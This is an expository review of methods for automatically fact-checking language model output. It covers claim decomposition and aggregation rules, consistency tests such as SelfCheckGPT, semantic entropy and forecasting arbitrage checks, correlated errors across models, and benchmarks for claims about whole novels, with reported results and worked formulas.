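Marinescu and colleagues tested this on 157 human-labeled biographies, running every system on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. FactReasoner reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's method and 0.64 for VeriScore's. Most of the gain came from comparing each subclaim with the passages retrieved for all the others. When FactReasoner used only the passages retrieved for the subclaim itself, its F1 was 0.71. Adding the relations between passages made no difference.

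FactReasoner connects subclaims to passages and passages to one another, but not subclaims to one another. It can therefore weigh conflicting evidence about whether 36 patients improved, but it can't represent the inference marked by "so" in the trial summary.

### Combining the labels

FActScore uses an average, which gives the share of subclaims that pass. A majority rule accepts the text if more than half pass. The strictest rule rejects the text if any subclaim fails.

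Suppose a text has 12 subclaims and the verifier is right about each one 95% of the time, whether the subclaim is true or false. Suppose also that its mistakes are independent. Under the strictest rule, the probability that a wholly true text passes is

$$0.95^{12}\approx 0.54$$

The next table compares the three rules on this text and on one with a single false subclaim.

| Rule | All 12 subclaims true | 11 true, 1 false |
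|---|---|---|
| Average: expected score | 95% | 87.5% |
| Majority: chance of passing | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Fail if any part fails: chance of passing | 54% | 3% |

The strictest rule catches 97% of the texts with one error, but it also rejects 46% of the texts with none. Passing 95% of wholly true texts would require a verifier that is right 99.6% of the time. Between 81% and 90% of wholly true texts would pass if they had two to four subclaims, but only 20% would pass if they had 31, the average for the biographies in FactReasoner's test.

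A majority rule almost never detects a single error. The error lowers the average score by 7.5 points, but the verifier's random mistakes typically move it by about 6 points, so one score is weak evidence of whether a text contains an error.

A verifier's mistakes are not fully independent. If it misreads a table, it may get several subclaims wrong at once. If its mistakes on true subclaims always occurred together, 95% of wholly true texts would pass even under the strictest rule. For most systems, the share that passes is probably between 54% and 95%. Developers would have to measure it on whole texts, because accuracy on single subclaims does not determine it.

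If a text simply asserts A and B and C, one false part makes the whole false, so the strictest rule is logically correct. But under this rule, a mistake about the trial's length would make the example summary fail, even though the length has little to do with whether the drug works. The average can be too lenient. A summary with 11 correct details and a false conclusion would score 92%, even with a perfect verifier, because every subclaim gets the same weight no matter how much the text emphasizes it. Padding a text with trivial facts also raises its score, as does splitting one true fact into several overlapping subclaims, which SAFE did with Longwood House.

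### True events in a misleading order

Splitting a claim into smaller facts can lose the order of events, just as it can lose emphasis. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. Mike was violent towards Amy, who left him and later went out with John. If a summary puts the outing before the violence, the outing appears to have provoked it. Each event in the summary did happen, so checking them one at a time doesn't reveal the error.

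To test detectors on this kind of error, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each correct summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with the instruction that each new event happened after the previous ones. The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order:

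$$\text{shuffle degree}=\frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of events. The easiest versions reverse 80 to 90% of the pairs, and the hardest reverse 5 to 15%. Two annotators checked 200 of the misleading summaries. At every level of difficulty, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original and at least 98% kept all the events intact.

The detectors scored each summary against the full transcript or book text. Zheng and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated correct summaries from misleading ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, so guessing gives 50%.

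| Detector | What it checks | Average AUC | AUC on hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Single facts | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole summary | 63.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Single facts and their order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

With the same model, splitting the summary into facts reduced the AUC from 64% to 50%. FActScore gave high scores to nearly everything. A stronger verifier would not solve this, because splitting the summary removes the order of events. A stronger model reading the whole summary might well do better than GPT-4o-mini. The benchmark's results cover only models from 2024 and 2025.

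DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptions that don't depend on time, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and checks each one against the source. It then puts the correct events into two lists, one in the order the source gives and one in the order the summary gives, and compares them. The score is

$$\alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

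where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the shuffle degree of the two lists, and $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events. In the story about Amy, moving the outing to the front reverses two of the three pairs, so $S_{EO}$ is 1/3. With three true events and no descriptions, DoveScore gives 0.33 where FActScore would give 1.

DoveScore is much better than other methods that split the text, but only one point better than asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole summary, and on the hardest level it is slightly worse. The model has to extract the events, check them and sort them twice, and a mistake at any of these stages affects the score.

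Zheng and colleagues describe the misleading summaries as made entirely of truthful statements. The statements about individual events are true, but a summary that places the violence after the outing also makes a false claim about their order. A splitter could extract "Mike was violent after Amy went out with John" as a separate subclaim, and an ordinary verifier could then reject it.

Splitting a causal claim can hide an error in it, because some splitters have instructions to remove the causal link. CREDENCE (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a system for splitting claims and repairing the results, has its model split "A because B" into A and B. In the paper's example, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" should become one statement that the database crashed at 09:18 and another that the website went offline. If the database did crash but an expired certificate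 took the website down, the original sentence would be false and both statements would still be true.

### True observations, false relation

A summary can also misstate how its facts relate. Take the claim that "more patients improved on the drug than on the placebo, and the advantage was greatest in severe pain". The first half is correct. To check the second half, a verifier must combine four figures from the trial's table. It is false, because the drug's advantage was 30 percentage points in moderate pain (28 of 40 patients improved, against 16 of 40 on the placebo) and zero in severe pain.

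Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created claims of this sort for *When Verification Fails*. They started with true claims, already verified by people, about clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. For each one, GPT-5-mini listed five observations that a reader could take directly from the source, three relations that each combined at least two observations, and three conclusions drawn from those relations. It then altered one relation or conclusion, for instance by swapping the scope or overgeneralising, and wrote a new claim around the altered version, so that the most obvious part was still true but a less obvious part was false. People then removed the ambiguous and accidentally true claims, which left about 200 for each type of source.

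All eight commercial models in the study rejected these claims less often than the ordinary false claims in the same benchmarks, which typically contain a wrong number or a reversed trend. The difference ranged from 2 to 27 percentage points. Results for three of the models on two types of source show the pattern:

| Model and source | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False relations rejected |
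|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trial reports | 80% | 94% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, trial reports | 86% | 87% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trial reports | 76% | 92% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4, charts | 56% | 93% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, charts | 76% | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, charts | 53% | 95% | 83% |

The models that caught more of the false relations also rejected more true claims. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stricter than Gemini 3.0 Flash but no better at telling true relations from false ones.

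They then gave the models a list of the relevant observations, which removed the need to find them but made no consistent difference. Adding the relations between the observations helped somewhat. When the models also received the correct conclusions, they rejected nearly all the false claims about trial reports and tables. The main difficulty is therefore combining facts, and decomposition usually provides only a list of separate facts.

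Liu and colleagues also tried splitting directly. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list a claim's subclaims and to accept the claim only if the evidence supported every one of them. The model caught more of the false relations but wrongly rejected more true claims, so it became stricter but not more accurate. The test covered only one model and one prompt, and a system that searches for evidence separately for each subclaim might do better. Training a small model, Qwen3 8B, on similar claims also mainly taught it to reject more claims.

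### Does splitting improve the verdict?

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether splitting makes a verifier more accurate on ordinary errors. *MiniCheck* compared checking whole sentences with checking their parts, using datasets made up mostly of sentences written by language models. GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 75.3% on whole sentences and 75.6% after splitting, when a sentence failed if any of its parts failed. Among seven smaller verifiers, the effect of splitting ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting takes two to four times as many checks, depending on the dataset, and it raised the cost of GPT-4 from $107 to $212.

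These sentences usually had only two to four parts, and the verifier already had the document it needed. Splitting may still help find documents, as *MiniCheck* acknowledges, because a search for a long claim can miss a page that covers only one part of it.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, looked more closely at the role of evidence. They used 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events, and news articles published within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 subclaims. Three doctoral students labelled each subclaim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. The model Qwen3 14B then classified each rumour as true or false, excluding those that were never settled.

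The next table gives the macro-F1 for these final verdicts. The rows show which evidence Qwen received, and the columns show whether it also received a label for each subclaim.

| | No labels | Labels from people | Labels from Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all articles | 0.564 | | |
| Subclaims, all articles repeated for each | 0.581 | 0.587 | 0.434 |
| Subclaims, each with its own sentences | 0.549 | 0.627 | 0.596 |

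Splitting raised F1 by at most 0.06, the only gain in F1 that Akhter and colleagues found to be significant. That gain required people to choose the evidence and label every subclaim correctly. With the same evidence but no labels, Qwen did slightly worse than on the unsplit rumour. When it used its own labels with all the articles, F1 fell by 0.13. On two other datasets, which had no human labels or matched evidence, splitting reduced F1 by 0.07 for claims with six to ten sources each and by a statistically insignificant 0.01 for claims about COVID-19.

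Akhter and colleagues also argue that a labeller should answer "unverified" when it is unsure, because a wrong label does more harm than a missing one. This is plausible, but their scores don't clearly support it. With matched evidence, a small network answered "unverified" for 35% of subclaims, and its labels led to a final F1 of 0.58. Qwen answered "unverified" for 16%, and its labels led to an F1 of 0.60. The small network's results also varied widely between runs.

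Tran and colleagues report the largest gains, measured as accuracy on five fact-checking benchmarks. They used Qwen3 8B to split the claims and a specially trained version of it to check them. CREDENCE instructs the model to keep every name, number and reporting verb such as "said" or "warned". A program then looks for missing names and numbers, repeated subclaims, and subclaims that still contain two statements, and tries to fix these problems.

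| Benchmark | No splitting | FActScore-style splitting | CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 80.9% | 90.0% |
| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8% | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.0% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 49.4% | 71.2% |

With the same model, splitting produced a gain of 2 points or a loss of 20 on CovidFact, depending on the instructions for splitting. Tran and colleagues found that FActScore-style splitting sometimes changed a claim's meaning. For example, it dropped the number from "1,000 years", and it turned a report of what people said they thought into a plain statement of what they believed.

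Tran and colleagues attribute the large gain on SciFact to its claims combining two or three assertions in one sentence. If the evidence strongly supports two of them and contradicts the third, a verifier that checks the whole claim at once may label it "supported". If the claim is split first, the verifier checks the contradicted assertion separately and can reject it.

Whether that rejection changes the verdict depends on how the subclaim verdicts are combined. A majority rule would still accept the false claim, because two of its three subclaims are true. A stricter rule, under which one refuted subclaim refutes the whole claim, would correctly reject it. Tran and colleagues describe their rule as a majority rule in one place and as the stricter rule in another.

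The 26-point gain on SciFact may overstate how much splitting helps. Tran and colleagues count 124 refuted and 64 supported claims in the benchmark, so a program that rejected every claim would score 66%, while their verifier scored only 54% without splitting. They also report that only 12% of the claims use a conjunction to join separate assertions, so splitting those claims can explain at most 12 points of the gain. The rest may come from splitting other kinds of sentence, or from a stricter rule that pushes verdicts towards "refuted" in a benchmark where most claims are refuted. A fair test would judge the unsplit claims just as strictly.

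Developers can also train a model to split claims to suit a particular verifier. Tran and colleagues cite a gain of up to 6.2 points in macro-F1 for the splitter by Magomere and colleagues. They also cite DyDecomp, a 2025 system by Lu and colleagues, which learns to produce subclaims that raise the verifier's confidence. Its results suggest that the best size for a subclaim depends on the verifier. Training for confidence is risky, though, because a verifier can be confident about a subclaim that has lost its qualifiers.

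Splitting should help most when a claim joins several statements, one of them is false, and the evidence for each is in a different place. The splitter also has to preserve the details, and the verifier has to be right about nearly every part. *MiniCheck* found that splitting adds little when the sentence is short and a capable verifier already has the right document. Splitting is likely to make detection worse when the verifier is given the same articles for every subclaim and its mistakes carry over to the final verdict.

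None of these conditions helps with "the drug relieves pain", because the error is not in any figure in the trial report. A checker could verify the whole summary as well as its parts. In the MontageLie experiment, when GPT-4o-mini read whole summaries, it detected some misleading ones that it could not detect from single facts, and the extra check requires only one more call to the model. Zheng and colleagues did not test the two checks together, so how much this would add is unknown.

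## Do a model's contradictions reveal its errors?

When a model gives two answers that cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, and a checker can see this without knowing the right answer. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and an overgeneralisation is quite likely to be this kind of error.

Unlike decomposition, which requires evidence to compare with each subclaim, a *consistency test* requires only more answers from the same model. It therefore also works when there is no source to check, as with a forecast. Some consistency tests repeat one question and compare the answers, while others ask several related questions and check whether the answers contradict each other.

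### Asking the same question again

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) assumes that a model's answers about a familiar subject will resemble one another, while invented details will change from one answer to the next. The method generates 20 more answers to the same request, at a high temperature so that they vary. A language model then decides whether each new answer supports each sentence of the original. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the average is the sentence's inconsistency score. If 15 of the 20 new answers don't support a sentence, it scores 0.75. For descriptions of a model's internal state, a similar signal is whether a claim recurs across neighbouring tokens, the word fragments that a model processes one at a time.

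Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the detector flags more sentences. The method scored 93%, while flagging sentences at random would score 73%, the share that contained errors. On the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not invented throughout, it scored 53%, against 30% for guessing. That score rose to 65% when the same language model instead compared the sentences with the opening of the real Wikipedia article. The extra answers can therefore be used in place of evidence, but they are less effective.

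Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a related measure for short answers. For example, a model may answer a question about the target of the drug sotorasib with "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and the next time with "KRAS G12D", which is not. Their method samples about ten answers, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

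$$SE=-\sum_{c}p(c)\ln p(c)$$

In the simplest version, $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

$$SE=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers would give 0, even if all ten were wrong.

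Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. An older measure that counts every change of wording as uncertainty reached 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only for arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

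### When do two answers mean the same thing?

Semantic entropy depends on how a program groups a model's answers. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers into one group if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" pass this test as answers to a question about the capital of France. But when they asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date. The program therefore formed two groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful, although the answers did not conflict.

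General claims often differ like this. Ten summaries of the back-pain trial might include "the drug relieves pain", "the drug relieves back pain in adults" and "most patients on the drug improved". If a checker treats the first as a claim about everyone, the first claim entails the second, but not vice versa. A strict program would therefore report high entropy even if the model was consistent about what the trial found. A looser program would put all three summaries into one group, which would hide the overgeneralisation.

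Paragraphs add another difficulty, because two samples may cover different things. One generated biography may describe a person's family and the next their profession, without either contradicting the other. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by splitting each biography into claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They then calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

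That procedure reintroduces the weakness of decomposition. Given the subclaim "the drug relieves pain", a model would probably write a question such as "What does the drug do?", and every answer could be "It relieves pain".

### Asking questions that logic connects

A checker can also ask related questions and test whether the answers fit together. Software testers have long done this when they don't know what a program's correct output should be. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to programs that judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is travelling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin". So the first sentence must contradict the third. A classifier built on the early language model BERT had an F1 of about 0.90 on a standard test,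 yet it broke this rule in about 46% of the cases where the rule applied.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put such tests into a general form:

$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\ \Rightarrow\ Q(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots)$$

Here $x_1, x_2,\dots$ are questions and $f(x_1), f(x_2),\dots$ are the model's answers. $P$ is a relation between the questions, and $Q$ is a relation that the right answers must have when $P$ holds. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. When $P$ holds and $Q$ fails, at least one of the answers is wrong, but the test does not show which.

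Checking for contradictions can find errors in a system that no human can grade. Fluri and colleagues tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it. Across 400,000 positions, the two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.01%. In a similar test that rotated or mirrored the board, a search aimed at failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Passing a random set of checks is therefore weak evidence that a system has no serious contradictions.

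For language models that give probabilities, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote ten such rules. The simplest is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. If the correct probability of the claim is $p$, then

$$|0.7-p|+|0.5-(1-p)|\ \geq\ 0.7+0.5-1=0.2$$

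The two errors add up to at least 0.2 whatever $p$ is, so at least one of the two probabilities is off by 0.1 or more.

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues convert them into money. They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market, and the *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee no matter what happens. For a claim $x$ and its negation $\neg x$, to which the model gives probabilities $F(x)$ and $F(\neg x)$, the profit is

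$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))}+\sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right)$$

For 0.7 and 0.5, $V$ is about 0.043. The trader moves the prices to roughly 0.60 and 0.40 and earns about four cents, in a market with a one-dollar subsidy, whether the claim turns out true or false. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when $V$ is at least 0.01, which is the profit from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Some margin is necessary because a model's forecasts vary slightly from run to run. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1. For example, 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but give a profit of 0.057.

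OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, violated the negation rule in 58% of checks on questions from forecasting websites and in 52% of checks on questions from news articles. It did better on the rule that a claim can't be more probable than something it implies, which it violated in 27% and 18% of checks, respectively.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether forecasters that contradict themselves more are also less accurate, by comparing each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. The correlation for all ten rules together was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the rule connecting conditional probabilities, $F(P)\,F(Q|P)=F(P\text{ and }Q)$, it was 0.92 and 0.71. For negation, it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. These correlations compare whole forecasters,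 and they partly reflect that better models are both more accurate and more consistent. They do not show that the forecasts that contradict each other are the inaccurate ones.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's probabilities to make its answers to related questions more consistent. The adjusted forecasts broke fewer of the rules they were adjusted to follow, but they were not reliably more accurate and did not reliably do better on other rules. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check tracks accuracy more closely.

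### Three checks for the trial summary

A checker could apply the same approach to the summary "the drug relieves pain". In the table, "works" means the drug gives patients a better chance of improving than the placebo does.

| Check | Questions for the model | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | How likely is it that the drug works in adults with long-standing back pain? How likely is it that it does not? | The two probabilities add up to 1 |
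| Scope | How likely is it that the drug works in both moderate and severe pain? How likely is it that it works in severe pain? | The probability for both cannot be higher than the probability for severe pain |
| Averages | By how many percentage points did the drug raise the improvement rate in the trial overall, in moderate pain and in severe pain? | The overall figure is two thirds of the figure for moderate pain plus one third of the figure for severe pain |

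The weights in the last row come from the trial, in which 40 of the 60 patients in each group had moderate pain. A model that correctly answers 20 points overall and 30 points for moderate pain can pass only by answering 0 for severe pain, the fact the summary leaves out. But a model that answers 20 to all three questions also passes, even though its answers for moderate and severe pain are wrong.

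The questions use more exact wording than the summary because someone can accept both the generic claim "the drug relieves pain" and the claim "the drug does not relieve severe pain" without contradiction. The checker also has to confirm that the rule holds for the reworded questions. Paleka and colleagues used an extra call to a language model to reject sets of questions that did not have the intended relation.

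If the model's answers break a rule, the summary may still be right, because the error may be in one of the follow-up answers. The contradiction narrows the search by showing the checker which part of the trial report to read. Passing every check is evidence that the summary is right only to the extent that wrong summaries pass less often than right ones.

### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more at a moderate temperature. If the answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called it a *self-consistent error*. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions for nine models from 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

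As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent. Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a larger one gets 8 wrong, and 5 of each model's errors are self-consistent. Asking each question repeatedly could expose up to 15 of the small model's errors but at most 3 of the larger model's. It is unclear whether the trend continues in today's much stronger models.

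Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on one set of questions and tested them on the other. The table shows the AUC averaged over the models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The model's own verdict on whether the answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
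| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier that reads the model's activations | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a classifier that reads a second model's activations | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. This is almost true by definition, because these wrong answers are unanimous and some right answers are not. The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative. Even the classifier, which uses the numbers representing the model's internal state, was worse at distinguishing repeated errors from right answers.

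The second model in the last row reads the question and the first model's answer but does not write an answer. Some of the improvement may come from the second model being better. A classifier trained and tested on science questions scored 0.83 at detecting errors by the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 using Qwen's own activations. Adding activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score to 0.88, but Llama's activations alone gave 0.87. A small Llama model's activations alone gave 0.81, no better than Qwen's, but combining the two gave 0.85, so a different model can help even when it isn't stronger.

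Overgeneralisation seems to be an error that a model repeats. Peters and Chin-Yee found generalised conclusions in the great majority of LLaMA 3.3's summaries. They did not sample many summaries of the same abstract, but with a tendency this strong, most new summaries would probably be as broad as the first. SelfCheckGPT would then count the broad conclusion as well supported.

### Do different models make the same errors?

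In a consistency test, a second model can help only where it does not share the first model's error. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between models' errors. The large Llama model consistently repeated the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error.

Other studies found much more agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote does not show which model was right.

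The figures of 9.6% and 87% measure different things. Tan and colleagues' figure is a share of all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the larger model answered correctly. The legal study's figure covers only models that were wrong about the same question, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers to choose from. So a second model is useful when it correctly answers questions that the first gets wrong, but if both are wrong, they have a good chance of agreeing.

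*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation comes from surprising events, which make every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction, rather than from shared mistakes. Even so, asking all three models adds little to asking one.

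The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or architecture.

These results come mostly from questions with a fixed set of answers, so they don't show how often two models overgeneralise the same source. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that models from several companies tend to overgeneralise, which suggests that a second model may well accept the first one's overgeneralisation. A Claude model would probably be a better check on LLaMA 3.3's summaries than DeepSeek, because the Claude models in that study stayed closer to the abstracts.

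### Models that judge their own output

Many automated systems have a model write something and then review it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether the review agrees with what the model was trying to write. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question in a separate prompt. In another, the model gives an example of a concept with a list of true attributes, then judges whether the example has them all. If the two steps disagree, the model made a mistake in at least one of them.

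They ran 12 tests of this sort on ten models, covering 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average score was 0.89 when models judged their own examples of a concept, but only 0.40 on the "none of the above" test.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared models' agreement with how often they repeated medical mistakes from a collection of language model errors confirmed by clinicians. Models with higher agreement repeated *more* of these mistakes, even after the analysis adjusted for their scores on medical exam questions. A 0.1 rise in agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. With only ten models, the evidence is modest (p = 0.036 after accounting for the similarity of results from the same model).

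The connection also disappears within a single model. How consistent a model's answers are about one medical concept compared with another does not help predict where it will repeat mistakes (p = 0.66). A hospital could perhaps use the measure to choose between models, but not to find the chosen model's wrong answers.

Paleka and colleagues found the opposite for forecasting, where more consistent models tended to be more accurate. The tests may explain some of the difference. A model can score well at judging its own output by approving whatever it sees, including its own overgeneralisations. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

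### Texts designed to produce overgeneralisations

Even when a model's summaries all agree, the probabilities it gave to individual words may show that it was uncertain. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, combined the two signals, agreement and word probability, and tested them on seven sets of tasks. One set consists of invented financial texts, most of them designed to provoke one of ten kinds of error. The texts meant to provoke overgeneralisation contain only claims with a narrow scope. For example, the use of digital advice tools rose by 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter, and a model overgeneralises if it reports the 12% rise without those limits. Other texts are designed to make the model add a false causal link or drop a qualification.

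Each model summarised each text ten times, and a program grouped summaries with similar enough meanings. In 99% of the cases with an error, all ten summaries fell into one group, so semantic entropy was 0. Two summaries of the same text are bound to be similar overall, even if only one drops "in the Asia-Pacific region". The next table gives the AUC for five detectors on these texts.

| Signal | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 |
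|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Degrees of similarity between summaries, without groups | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Token probabilities multiplied by dissimilarity | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Trained classifier that uses both signals | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Measuring degrees of similarity worked fairly well for GPT-5.4 but no better than guessing for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5.4's interface also returned less information about token probabilities, which put the token-probability signal at a disadvantage. The trained classifiers were the most consistent across all the tasks and models, and the best of them scored within 0.05 of the top score in 20 of 26 comparisons. However, they need labelled errors from the same kind of task. On the financial texts, the detectors caught few additional errors even when many more false alarms were permitted.

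These scores pool all ten kinds of error, so a detector could score well by catching wrong numbers while missing every overgeneralisation. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4.1 judged each summary twice and Pawar and colleagues counted an error if either judgement reported one. Liao and colleagues found that an LLM judge was least reliable when it labelled a claim as overstated. To find out whether these signals detect overgeneralisation, researchers would have to score the overgeneralised summaries separately, using labels from people who had compared each summary with its source.

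## How can a claim about a whole book or literature be checked?

A checker has to read everything the claim covers and look for evidence both for and against it. Models can now do this well enough to be useful, but they still disagree with careful human readers about many claims. Checking each citation is easier, but it misses uncited conclusions, evidence the writer left out, and sources that are wrong.

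### Claims about whole novels

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024. Five models, which had probably not seen such recent books in training, summarised 26 of them, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They rated 91% of the claims from Claude 3 Opus, the best model, as faithful, and 69% of those from Mixtral, the worst.

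The labels cost $5,200, so Kim and colleagues tested whether a model could replace the readers. They used only the claims with a clear label from seven of the shorter books, 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful. A model judged one claim at a time, with varying amounts of evidence. The table gives the F1 score for detecting unfaithful claims. Flagging every claim as unfaithful would score 0.17.

| Evidence | Model | F1 |
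|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 |
| Five passages found by keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 |
| Quotations chosen by the readers | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 |

The readers' quotations helped the model barely more than a keyword search did. A short quotation can settle a question for someone who remembers the rest of the novel, but a model that sees only the quotation lacks that context.

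Claude 3 Opus was unreliable even with the whole book. Of its mistakes, 23% involved information outside the story, 21% involved judgements that needed common sense, and 13% came from mixing up characters. One unfaithful claim in the full collection was that a novel had a non-linear narrative with flashbacks. A reader rejected it because the story is largely linear, but no single sentence in the book says so.

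The readers also found general claims hard to document. One wrote that for some of them "I could recite the entire book". Another knew at once whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. A tool that looks for one supporting passage is therefore poorly suited to such claims, even when a human reader can judge them easily.

### Later models

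In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, called NoCha, from 67 recent novels. Readers of the books wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, and the largest share of the pairs requires reasoning over the whole book. In one pair, the claims differ on whether a character works out what kind of portal a key opens. She does not, because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning. A model gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly, so random guessing earns 25%. Karpinska and colleagues report scores of 59% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3 Opus on books of up to 75,000 tokens, and 55% and 49% on books of 75,000 to 127,000 tokens.

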